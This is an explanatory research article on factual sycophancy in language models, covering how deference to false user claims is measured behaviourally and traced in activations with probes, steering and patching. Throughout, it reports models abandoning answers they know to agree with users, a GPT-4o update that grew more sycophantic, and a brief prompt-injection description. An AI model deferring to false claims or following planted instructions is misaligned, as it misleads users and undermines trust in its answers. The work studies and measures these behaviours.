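# Internal signatures of a language model deferring to a user against its own beliefs

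## The question and the concepts it needs

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. It is easiest to study on factual questions, because there is a right answer to check against. Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model answers Canberra. The user replies, "I believe it is Sydney," and the model apologises and agrees.

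Canberra is the model's neutral answer, the one it gives when the prompt contains the question but no claim about the answer. It comes from parametric knowledge, which is the information stored in the model's weights during training. The user's remark creates a knowledge conflict, in which a claim in the prompt contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. Switching from the neutral answer to a user's false and unsupported claim is factual sycophancy, or deference for short. If the user had said Canberra, the model's "yes, that's right" would have been genuine agreement.

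Deference is part of a wider and mostly useful ability to revise an answer based on information in the prompt. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) call this in-context updating in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* A model without this ability would ignore a corrected date or a new search result. Changing an answer is therefore a fault only when the evidence available at the time didn't justify the change.

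Current models differ widely in how much they defer to users. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured how much a model's stated confidence in a proposition shifts with the stance implied by the user's prompt. Among flagship models in ordinary conversation, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored close to zero, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored +28. With instructional prompts, every model became much more likely to go along with claims it would otherwise resist.

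### Three accounts of the same reply

At least three things could have happened inside the model before it wrote "Sydney". Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, uses the same example to distinguish two of them. In the first, blind agreement, the model has learned to please the user, and nothing in its processing marks "Sydney" as wrong. The fact about Canberra is still in the weights, as the neutral answer shows, but the model does not apply it to the user's sentence. (Agreement can also come from not knowing the fact, so the sycophancy dataset in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) includes only facts that a small model already judged correctly.) In the second, which Pandey calls registered-but-overridden, the model flags "Sydney" with the same machinery it uses for any false statement, but later components produce agreement anyway.

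The remaining possibility is that the user's claim changed what the model represents as true. The model would then represent "the capital of Australia is Sydney" as true for the rest of the conversation, so it would have no error signal left to override. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, observed such reversals in conversations with a strong element of role play. This doesn't establish whether a single sentence from a user can have the same effect.

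The transcript alone cannot show which of these accounts is correct, because all of them end in the same words. Asking the model whether it really agrees does not help much, because its reply is also output, produced with the user's claim still in context. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad point out that agreement does not imply that the model has come to judge the user's answer correct. Behavioural tests, such as telling the model that the user will never see its answer, can narrow the options but provide only indirect evidence.

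Each explanation calls for a different fix. If the model agrees without registering the error, it has a competence problem, and developers need to train it to check what users assert. If it does register the error, engineers could monitor that signal or strengthen its influence on the reply. If the representation itself has changed, a monitor that looks for statements the model represents as false will miss the falsehood. Developers would then have to intervene earlier, by changing how much weight the model gives to unsupported assertions, at the risk of making it ignore good corrections too. One explanation may not fit every model or question, and a single reply may combine them. For example, an error signal may appear midway through the computation and disappear by the end.

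### Reading the internal state

Deciding between the accounts means looking at the computation. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. The model consists of a stack of layers. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream at one position after layer l is

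h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is what the layer's attention heads contribute and m(l) is the contribution of a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to choose its next token.

Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one. In the example, the word "Sydney" appears before the model starts its reply, so attention heads have to carry the user's claim forward to that point. This makes them a natural place to look for the mechanism of deference. What one layer writes to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. A signal that the claim is wrong can therefore remain in the stream alongside a stronger push towards agreement, as the registered-but-overridden account requires.

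To find such a mark, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one property off the model's activations (the numbers a network computes while it runs). Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, use the standard form

P(y = 1 | x) = σ(x · w)

in which x is an activation vector, w is a learned list of weights, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For the Sydney case, a researcher would collect prompts in which users name the wrong capital and prompts in which they name the right one, fit w to tell them apart, and test it on countries absent from the training set. Zhao and colleagues read the final position of the prompt, because the model produces the first token of its answer from there. A probe that succeeds shows that the information is present in an easily extracted form. Whether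 the model uses that information is a further question.

A difference-in-means direction does a similar job without fitting a classifier. It is the average activation on examples with a property minus the average on examples without it. In Pandey's notation, for N pairs of examples,

d = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

where aᵢ⁺ is the activation on the i-th example with the property and aᵢ⁻ the activation on its counterpart. Take an imaginary model whose vectors have only two entries. If its activations average (3, 1) when the user names a wrong capital and (1, 1) when the user names the right one, then d = (2, 0). A new activation of (2.8, 5) has a dot product with d of 5.6. The midpoint between the two groups scores 4, so the new case falls on the "wrong capital" side. Applied to plain true and false statements, the same subtraction gives a truth direction, along which the two kinds of statement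 separate. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, introduced this technique as mass-mean probing and found evidence that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements linearly.

The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. If three cases of deference score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three cases of genuine agreement score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, then eight of the nine possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.89. Because AUROC measures only ranking, using a probe to flag deference also requires choosing a threshold. When deference is rare, most of the flagged cases can be false alarms even if the AUROC is high.

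### Changing the internal state

Probes don't change the model, so researchers have to intervene on a signal to learn what it does. Steering does this by adding a direction d to the activations h while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αd, where α sets the strength. If adding an "incorrect claim" direction changes the model's answer from Sydney back to Canberra, that direction can influence the reply. However, Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along one direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

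In ablation, a researcher sets an attention head's output to zero, or removes a direction from the residual stream, and looks for behaviour that depended on it. Suppose that after a few heads are ablated, the model gives in more often to a user who says Australia's capital is Sydney, but still answers "Canberra" when the user states no view. Those heads then seem to matter for resisting the user but not for knowing the capital. The result also depends on what replaces the original activation. Besides zero, the options in the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) include average values, random values and activations from another input. A crude replacement can put the model in a state it never normally enters, and the behaviour may then break for reasons that have little to do with the ablated component.

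Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. The procedure, which *PatchLens* (2026) explains for non-experts, takes two prompts and three passes through the model. Here one prompt would contain "I believe it is Canberra" and the other "I believe it is Sydney". The researcher runs both, then runs the Sydney prompt again with the activation at one layer and position replaced by its counterpart from the Canberra run. If the model now answers Canberra, that activation was enough, in this context, to change the answer. If it still answers Sydney, the relevant information was elsewhere. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the user's claim affects the answer.

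### What "belief" means

Describing a model as deferring "against its own beliefs" requires only a minimal notion of belief. In this sense, a model believes something if it consistently answers that way and a researcher can read the answer from its internal state. For example, it believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia if it gives that answer across rewordings of the bare question and its activations separate the true statement from the false one. The internal state is necessary because without it belief would reduce to output, and the three accounts would no longer differ. Consistent answers are also necessary, since a probe might find a pattern in the activations that the model never acts on.

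This thin definition includes no further assumptions about experience, sincerity or intent. Pandey limits the word "lying" in the same way, using it to mean a linear signal that distinguishes true from false assertions. Lampinen and colleagues are even more cautious. In one of their conversations, a model argued both sides of a question in turn, and its representation of what was factual flipped with the side it was taking. They think role play describes this better than belief does. The thin definition can cover their case if one specifies the context, because an answer that is stable when the question is asked alone may not be stable twenty turns into a conversation.

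### Where sycophancy is thought to come from

To build a chat model, developers first pretrain a base model on a large body of text, then train it on sample answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a preference model to predict their choices. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. If people like being agreed with, this procedure rewards agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although truthfulness raised an answer's chances too.

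Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training enlarges such a bias. In an idealised version of RLHF, each possible answer changes in probability according to its reward:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

where β measures how hard the training pushes. Say the base model agrees about Sydney 20% of the time, and the preference model gives agreement one point and correction none. Agreement rises to about 40% at β = 1 and about 65% at β = 2. Under weak optimisation, the direction of the change depends on whether agreeing answers earn more on average than correcting ones. Its size depends also on the starting point, and a base model that almost never agreed would barely move.

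One public example is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

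Preference data is probably only part of the explanation. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found only a weak preference for agreement in three datasets. The chosen answer was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, but ties were the most common outcome. The preference was often largest where the user was right. They note that such data might still teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared base models with their later versions and found that two behaviours emerged at different stages. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave a professor's word more weight than an unreliable person's. Dropping a stated answer when the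 user objects, as in the Sydney exchange, was largely absent from base models but appeared in every model after post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. The base models cannot have learned their deference from human approval, so approval-seeking alone does not explain sycophancy.

### Three lines of research

Researchers on knowledge conflicts came to the question from a practical problem. Developers give models retrieved documents to make up for missing or outdated parametric knowledge, but the documents sometimes contradict that knowledge. Zhao and colleagues asked whether one can use the residual stream to detect such a conflict and to predict which source the model will follow. These become questions about deference when the contradiction comes from a user's remark about Sydney instead of a retrieved document.

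Research on sycophancy began with flattery and the wish for approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad connect it to research on knowledge conflicts by arguing that the behavior is less specific to users than the word "sycophancy" suggests. In their tests, models also adopted false claims attributed to other sources, and did so more often when the source appeared credible. They treat factual sycophancy as in-context updating that gives too much weight to an unsupported assertion.

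In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or email that a model is processing for someone else, hoping the model will follow it. As when a model defers to a user, text in the prompt competes with what the model would otherwise do. Defenders want to know whether an internal signal reveals the planted instruction before the model acts. An instruction is neither true nor false, so a truth direction is of little use. Researchers have to look for a sign that the model has detected the instruction, and then test separately whether the model follows it.

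## Establishing the model's own answer and whether a change is warranted

Before looking for an internal signal of deference, a researcher needs clear examples of it. Finding them means establishing, from behaviour alone, whether the model had its own answer and whether the prompt gave it a good reason to change that answer. For example, a model that never knew the capital of Australia has no belief to abandon when it agrees with a user who says Sydney. If a model did have an answer but has just read a reliable correction, it should change that answer.

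### Checking that the model had an answer

The usual method is to ask the question with no claim in the prompt and keep it only if the model answers correctly. One correct reply is weak evidence that it knows the answer, because a model guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter neutral-prompt filter, which requires each question to pass four tests.

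The first test compares the correct answer, y*, with the most probable alternative, y₂. The margin between them is

Δ = log p(y*) − log p(y₂)

and it has to be at least 1.0, which makes the correct answer about 2.7 times as probable as its closest rival. Next comes a limit on entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one answer, and the filter allows at most 1.5 nats (natural-log units). The researchers then repeat the margin test on paraphrases of the question and require a margin of at least 1.0 on every paraphrase. Finally, they draw 50 answers at temperature 1, where the model samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, and require at least 80% to be correct.

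Suppose a model gives Canberra a probability of 90% and three other cities 3.3% each. The margin is about 3.3, the entropy is about 0.44 nats, and about 45 of the 50 samples should be correct, so the question passes if rewording it makes no difference. A model that gives Canberra 50% and the other cities 18%, 16% and 16% also passes the entropy test and barely passes the margin test, but it fails the sampling test because about half of its answers are wrong. The entropy limit excludes nothing when there are four options, since even four equally likely answers have an entropy of only 1.39 nats. Anyone who uses these thresholds on multiple-choice data therefore relies mainly on the repeated sampling and the paraphrases.

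Without such a filter, an evaluator can mistake ignorance for sycophancy. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, asked models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao families 12,165 yes/no questions from Chinese search queries. With reasoning switched on, Qwen answered 29.3% of the questions incorrectly before any user had expressed a view, and 41.4% when the prompt included a user's false belief. Every wrong answer to a yes/no question agrees with the false belief, so an evaluator who saw only the second figure would attribute all of it to sycophancy.

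The models could also answer "Uncertain", so Liu and colleagues could compare questions the models knew with questions they did not. They ran 100 of the questions ten times each. Depending on the model and on whether reasoning was on, a user's false belief turned between 4.9% and 6.6% of initially correct answers into wrong ones, and between 8.3% and 39.9% of initially uncertain ones. In every setting, uncertain answers became wrong more often than correct answers did. A model with no answer of its own may adopt the user's belief just because it is the only hint in the prompt.

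However, a filter that keeps only questions whose answers the model firmly knows removes many of the questions on which models naturally defer. Qwen3-30B hardly ever deferred without intervention on the questions that passed Vennemeyer and colleagues' filter, but it agreed with the user's misinformation 49.8% of the time on an unfiltered set of questions about popular misconceptions. The filter does not explain the whole difference, because the filtered questions were also easier (many were sums such as 18 − 12). Still, a signal found in the remaining cases may not generalize to facts the model only partly knows. The filter also removes every question on which the model is consistently wrong, although a model can defer there too, by replacing one wrong answer with another.

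### Measuring how far the answer moved

The simplest measure is the answer-flip rate, the share of questions on which the model changes its initial answer after the claim appears. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) computed it for four small open-weight models in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. After each correct answer, the user named a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" Averaged over four datasets, Llama-3.1-8B switched to a wrong answer 70.5% of the time and Qwen3-8B 17.1%.

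These rates depend heavily on the questions. Gemma-3-4B gave way on 96.4% of fact-verification items but only 20.0% of numerical reasoning problems. Part of this gap may come from answers the model guessed without knowing, because Ma and colleagues counted a question as known after one correct answer, and a verdict on a claim is easier to guess than the result of a long calculation. Random variation can also inflate a flip rate. A model that answers "Canberra" in 80% of samples will answer differently one time in five even if nobody challenges it. Ma and colleagues avoided this by using greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable next token.

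A flip rate misses any movement that stops short of a new answer. Suppose the user's remark raises the probability of Sydney from 3% to 40%. The model still answers Canberra, so there is no flip, but the remark has had a large effect. The log-odds shift captures it:

shift = logit P(B | claim) − logit P(B | neutral), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

Here B is the answer the user asserts. The shift in the example is about 3.1. If the user casts doubt on the model's answer without offering an alternative, researchers can measure how far that answer's log-odds fall.

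Log-odds are preferable to percentages because equal steps correspond to equal multiples of evidence. *Pander Score* contrasts a move from 50% to 55%, which is a trivial 0.2 in log-odds, with a move from 95% to 99%, which is fewer percentage points but 1.65 in log-odds. The paper also applies the scale to ordinary prose, using other language models to estimate how much confidence a reply expresses. An employee who is nearly certain that a deal will fail, but tells an optimistic boss that there is still hope, has moved towards the boss's view without endorsing it.

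### Outcome or support

The easiest way to judge a changed answer is to check whether the new answer is true. Vennemeyer and colleagues label agreement this way, as sycophantic if the user's claim is false and genuine if it is true. This causes no problem on filtered questions, where the model's neutral answer is known to be true, because a false claim always contradicts that answer.

Judging a change of answer by whether the new answer is correct can go wrong in both directions. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a model names Tchaikovsky as the composer of a violin concerto, reads a reference note that credits the work to Max Bruch, and corrects itself. If the user had only said "I think it was Bruch", the model could have reached the same correct answer without a good reason for it. If a normally reliable textbook had contained a misprint, the model would have been reasonable to follow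 it, even though the answer would have been false. Shapira and colleagues, in their paper on in-context updating, therefore judge a change by the support available when the model answers. Scoring by outcome would hold the model responsible for information it could not have used.

Ma and colleagues measure two kinds of change for which both standards give the same result. "Unsupported yielding" is a move from a right answer to a wrong one under pressure alone, and "rational updating" is a move from a wrong answer to a right one after the model has seen evidence. This makes the scoring unambiguous, but it leaves out misleading evidence and lucky assertions, for which the standards give different results.

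Definitions of sycophancy differ on whether the change in the model's answer must be unwarranted. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) requires three conditions. First, the user gives a cue, such as a stated belief, a leading question or a claim to expertise. Second, the response moves towards that cue. Third, the move damages the response's "epistemic integrity", which includes factual grounding, scrutiny of premises, calibrated uncertainty and appropriate correction. A model that revises its answer on new evidence meets the first two conditions but not the third.

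Under this definition, a model can be sycophantic without making a factual error. Switching to Bruch on a bare assertion would arguably count, because the model gave up its independent judgment and was right only by luck. Factual sycophancy is narrower, since the claim must also be false. Almost all the difficulty lies in deciding when integrity has suffered, and Li and colleagues have tried their guidelines on only 48 items. For factual questions, probability theory gives a more exact standard, at least when the relevant quantities are known.

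### How much a claim should move the model

On a question with four options, the model might assign 90% probability to A and divide the other 10% evenly among B, C and D. A source then says the answer is B. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each option by the chance that the source would say B if that option were correct, then rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose the source is right 50% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. It says B with probability 0.5 if B is correct, and with probability 0.167 if any other option is correct. The products are

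A: 0.900 × 0.167 = 0.150
B: 0.033 × 0.500 = 0.017
C and D: 0.033 × 0.167 = 0.006 each

They sum to about 0.178, so A's share is 0.150 / 0.178, or about 84%. The table also shows the same calculation for a source that is right 90% of the time.

| Option | Before | After a 50% source says B | After a 90% source says B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 84% | 48% |
| B | 3.3% | 9.4% | 48% |
| C | 3.3% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
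| D | 3.3% | 3.1% | 1.8% |

The last column shows a tie because the source's accuracy equals the model's confidence in A. For any number of options, the model should switch only if the source's accuracy is higher than that confidence, provided that the source's errors are spread evenly over the wrong options and the model's remaining probability is spread evenly over the options other than A. On a four-option question, a source with accuracy r that favors B should raise the log-odds of B over A by log(3r / (1 − r)), whatever the model believed beforehand. This increase is 1.1 for the 50% source, 3.3 for the 90% source, and zero for a source that guesses at random.

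The example gives a rough scale for judging real measurements. Shapira and colleagues found that when a user asserted a wrong answer, the log-odds of that answer in Llama-3.1-8B rose by 5.59 on average. Under the example's assumptions, that shift would be justified if the source were right about 99% of the time. The increase was only slightly larger, 6.49, when they attributed the wrong answer to a source described as reliable. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 16.37 and 24.97, far more than any realistic source could justify. Shifts that large probably reflect output probabilities already very close to 0 or 1, so they are more useful for comparing conditions than as a literal measure of belief.

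The result also depends on which mistakes the source tends to make. People often mistake Sydney for Australia's capital, so a source saying "Sydney" is weaker evidence than a source naming a city nobody confuses with the capital. If the 90% source always named B when it was wrong, A would still have a 71% probability after the source said B, and the model should keep its answer.

Few of these numbers are available in a real conversation. Nobody knows how often the user is right about similar questions, which mistakes they tend to make, or how reliable they are when they say "I'm certain." The user may also have picked up the belief from the same web pages the model learned from, in which case their agreement adds little evidence. Even the model's measured starting confidence depends on how a researcher extracts it. Shapira and colleagues therefore use Bayes' rule as a standard for judging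 whether a change is warranted, and do not assume that models update this way. They leave open how much weight a model should give to claimed expertise or stated confidence, since that depends on the system's role and the stakes. Their experiments rely on extreme cases, such as a plainly false claim made without support.

### Using the model's own probabilities

One way around the missing numbers is to ask the model for them. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, do this for questions that often have no agreed answer, such as whether an action is moral or how a negotiation will end. For an outcome X and a piece of evidence E, they ask the model how likely X is, how likely E would be if X were true, and how likely E would be if X were false. From these they compute the probability the model should give X after seeing E:

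P*(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) (1 − P(X))]

Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to a negotiation ending in a deal. It also assigns an early concession a 50% probability in talks that succeed and 25% in talks that fail. After an early concession, it should raise its probability of a deal to 75%.

Atwell and colleagues then ask for that probability directly, using three prompts. The first includes nobody's opinion, the second includes a named third party's belief that the deal will happen, and the third attributes that belief to the user. If the imaginary model's answers are 75%, 78% and 88%, the third party's opinion raises the log-odds by 0.17, and attributing the same opinion to the user raises them by a further 0.73. The third party serves as a control because anyone's opinion may carry some information. Atwell and colleagues recognise that this control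 is imperfect, since a user who cites only one side may appear to favour it.

All six of the original models they compared this way moved further for the user than for the third party. The additional shift ranged from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. These shifts would move a model from 50% to about 52% and 76%, respectively. GPT-4o-mini shifted by 0.32 for a third party and by only 0.08 more for the user, so most of its movement came from hearing an opinion from anyone. All six are small or older models, and the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

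A second measure, Bayesian error, is the typical distance between the model's stated probability and P*. The user's opinion increased this error in some models and reduced it in others. Atwell and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a model already overreacts or underreacts to evidence. A push towards the user's view takes a model that has overshot P* further from it, but can by accident bring a model that has undershot closer. The overshooting case is true by arithmetic, so the finding is mainly a reason not to treat a fall in error as better reasoning.

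The error measure also counts any weight the model gives to the user's opinion as error, even if the user is worth listening to, because P* takes account of the evidence E but not of the opinion. The comparison with a third party is therefore the better guide to whether users receive special treatment. Neither approach measures the model's internal state. Atwell and colleagues explicitly treat the elicited probabilities as observable commitments, and a model with absurd but consistent estimates would score well.

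### The same false claim from different sources

Shapira and colleagues compared speakers using two frontier models from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They used MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, and kept the questions each model answered correctly under greedy decoding. They then added a sentence endorsing a wrong option, changing only the speaker between conditions. To make the suggestion tempting, they chose the wrong option that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, rated highest. One correct answer is weaker evidence of knowledge than consistent answers across repeated samples, so the models may not have reliably known some of the answers. This affects how often they gave way overall, but has much less effect on the comparison between speakers, which uses the same questions throughout.

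The models followed false claims from every type of source. A professor, a textbook or several experts in agreement persuaded them far more often than a user who said "I believe the answer is" followed by the wrong option. The user had more influence than a friend or stranger whose opinion the user passed on. Answers from a lookup tool were among the most persuasive, but for most models a user who merely reported what the tool had returned was nearly as persuasive. The apparent quality of the evidence seems to have mattered more than the channel through which it arrived.

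In another experiment, the prompt stated that an unnamed source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models adopted the source's wrong answer more often as its stated accuracy rose. Bayes' rule requires a shift in this direction, and a model that was only 80% sure is not at fault for following a source that is right 90% of the time. The trend does not show that the models shifted by the right amount. On a ten-option question, a source that is right 20% of the time is better than chance, but it should almost never overturn a confident answer.

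Shapira and colleagues also tested the user against another source. The prompt reported that a university professor favoured one wrong option and the user favoured another. The researchers swapped the two options between speakers and varied the order of the statements, so that neither content nor position could explain the result. When the models abandoned their original answer, they more often chose the option favoured by the source that appeared more trustworthy, in many cases by a large margin. This suggests that they were not changing their answers mainly to please the user.

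Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern with genuine evidence. When a model answered wrongly, they showed it a passage supporting the correct answer, presented either as a reference note or as the user's view. On average, all four models were less likely to correct themselves when the passage was presented as the user's view. Gemma-3-4B's correction rate was 59.8% with the reference note and 44.7% with the user's view. On questions about common misconceptions, however, presenting the passage as the user's view helped slightly. Together with *BASIL*, these results suggest that models give more weight to a user's word than to an anonymous opinion, but less than to a document or an expert.

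Models therefore still give users some special treatment, and the cause is unclear. Training may have taught them to favour the person they are talking to, or a first-person statement may read as more committed than hearsay. Even so, much of what looks like deference to users is a response to claims in general. The same paper's pruning experiments suggest this too, because removing weights that support deference also weakened useful updating.

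A low rate of deference can mean that a model is reluctant to update at all. In another comparison, the model had initially answered half of the questions wrong, and for those questions the suggested answer was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 was much better at resisting unsupported claims, but it also rejected many good corrections.

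### When the user cannot see the answer

A model might privately favour A but say B because the user will read the reply. To test this, Shapira and colleagues gave models the same questions and false beliefs under two sets of instructions. In the user-visible condition, the user would receive the answer and could respond. In the private-grader condition, only an independent grader would see the answer, and the user could never retrieve it or reply. In both conditions, they told the models that the score depended only on factual correctness.

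The models could have given the same answers in both conditions simply because they ignored these instructions. The researchers therefore checked whether the models understood who would see the answer and could act on that information. They asked the models who would receive the output, whether the user could respond, and whether correctness or approval determined the score. They also added a separate decision to the same prompt, between RELAY, which earned points only if the user received the response, and SAFE, which earned a fixed number of points either way. In one version RELAY was worth 0.8 points and SAFE 0.4, so the best choice depended on whether the user would receive the response. In other versions SAFE was always better, to detect any model that chose RELAY whenever the user was watching.

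A user's false belief moved the models towards the wrong answer by a similar amount whether the user or only the grader would see the reply. This counts against the idea that the models work out the correct answer and then adjust it for the reader.

The experiment does not rule out approval-seeking altogether. Training that rewards agreement could leave a model with a habit of agreeing whenever a prompt contains a user's belief, whether or not the user will see the reply. Even in the user-visible condition, the model had been told that approval would not affect its score, which removed much of the incentive to seek it. Ordinary chats contain no such assurance. A model may also understand an instruction about privacy without believing it. And because the reply was only an option letter, the experiment could not detect softer wording or half-concessions that a model might use only when the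 user is reading.

The result is also compatible with all three accounts of what happens inside the model, since each can produce agreement in both conditions. Distinguishing between the accounts requires evidence from the activations.

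## Detecting a conflict between stored knowledge and the prompt

Interpretability researchers first looked for such evidence by giving a model a document that contradicted its stored knowledge and searching the residual stream for a trace of the contradiction. If a user's false claim leaves a similar trace, that trace could be the error signal that the registered-but-overridden account requires.

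### How researchers build a conflict

A knowledge-conflict experiment needs a question the model can answer, a passage that supports its answer and a passage that supports a different one. Zhao and colleagues treated the model's neutral answer as its own. Their main results use NQ-Swap, a dataset of 4,746 pairs of passages based on real search questions. One passage in each pair has the answer replaced with another name, while the surrounding text stays the same. For example, "Sydney" might replace "Canberra" in a passage about Australia's capital, with every other detail still fitting Canberra.

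Each prompt then gets a conflict label, which depends only on which passage it contains. Conflict prompts also get a source label, which records whether the model answered from the context ("Sydney") or from its parametric knowledge ("Canberra"), which this literature usually calls memory.

Both labels can mislead. As in tests of sycophancy, a model may repeat a false claim only because it doesn't know the fact. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models on six kinds of fact. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters never named a book's author correctly, even when no passage interfered. A model can also fail to give an answer it knows for reasons unrelated to the claim. According to earlier work cited in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), six models did not use the answer they had learned in over 60% of cases when a passage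 preceded the question, even if the passage was irrelevant. An unrelated passage of the same length is therefore a useful control.

How much a model relies on context rather than memory also depends on wording. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a one-sentence falsehood with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models became more likely to give the false answer. Rephrasing the question could have an even larger effect. For Qwen3-14B, switching from a question-and-answer format to a sentence beginning "Of course" changed the share of answers drawn from memory by 95 percentage points. A probe that predicts whether an answer comes from memory or context on one template therefore needs testing on others.

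### The signal in the residual stream

Zhao and colleagues trained a separate conflict probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama3-8B, with no question shared between the training and test sets. Accuracy was at chance in the earliest layers, began to rise around layer 8, peaked at about 90% at layers 13 and 14, and then declined slightly. Beyond the peak, the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks were much less informative than the residual stream, which suggests that later layers carry the signal without adding to it. Llama2-7B showed the same pattern on NQ-Swap and two other datasets.

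A separate probe, trained only on conflict prompts, predicted which source the model would use, and did best at layers 16 and 17. Between layers 20 and 30, the activations were more skewed when the model followed the context, meaning that a few large entries accounted for more of their size. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) is more skewed than (2, 2, 2, 2), although both have length 4. The overall size of the activations hardly differed whichever source the model used. Zhao and colleagues don't explain why the skew appears.

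Linear probes detect the conflict most accurately two or three layers before they best predict whether the model will answer from the passage or from memory. This order is consistent with the model first comparing the two sources and then settling on an answer, but it is weak evidence for that sequence. A probe's accuracy peaks where the information is easiest to read linearly, and the model may have computed it earlier in another form. Chance-level accuracy in early layers is also weak evidence, because attention heads in those layers have had little opportunity to copy anything from the passage to the final position. A probe there for almost any property of the passage would start near chance.

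The probe may also be detecting incoherent text rather than a conflict. Swapping a name makes a passage slightly incoherent, and *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* treats this as a cue that the passage is implausible. One way to check would be to run the probe on swapped passages about facts the model doesn't know, which would be just as incoherent but wouldn't contradict the model's stored knowledge.

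### Newer models and other kinds of conflict

Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio (2026), in *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on Llama3-8B and reached about 80% accuracy at layer 13. They confirmed the location of the signal but got lower accuracy than the original experiment.

Results on whether the signal generalises are mixed. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) trained a conflict probe on data from knowledge editing, which changes single facts in a model, and found that the probe still worked on retrieved documents. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) studied conflicts in code generation and found that the signal was strongest in later layers and that probes transferred between domains mainly in larger models. The paper concludes that language models don't strongly encode a general concept of conflict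 as a linear direction, although such a direction begins to emerge in larger models. A probe trained on swapped names may therefore miss other kinds of contradiction.

Probes can also detect conflicts between pieces of evidence in the prompt, which don't involve the model's stored knowledge. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B several pieces of evidence that either contradicted each other or agreed. For most of the six kinds of conflict they studied, probes reached an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle to late layers, and the main trends held on GPT-OSS-20B. Conflicts over dates became detectable in early layers, while those involving misinformation or faulty reasoning became detectable later.

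Both answers are available in a conflict prompt, so a source probe trained on such prompts may learn how the model resolves disagreements instead of where its answer comes from. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoided this by making only one source available at a time. If a model could recall a name, they deleted it from the passage, and if it couldn't, they left the name in. Their probes reached a macro-F1 of up to 0.96, where 1.0 is perfect, on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Classifiers given only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so differences in wording explain some but not most of the success. Without retraining, the probes also outperformed an earlier probe on conflict prompts. Probes therefore seem able to detect where an answer came from separately from how the model resolves a conflict, at least for names.

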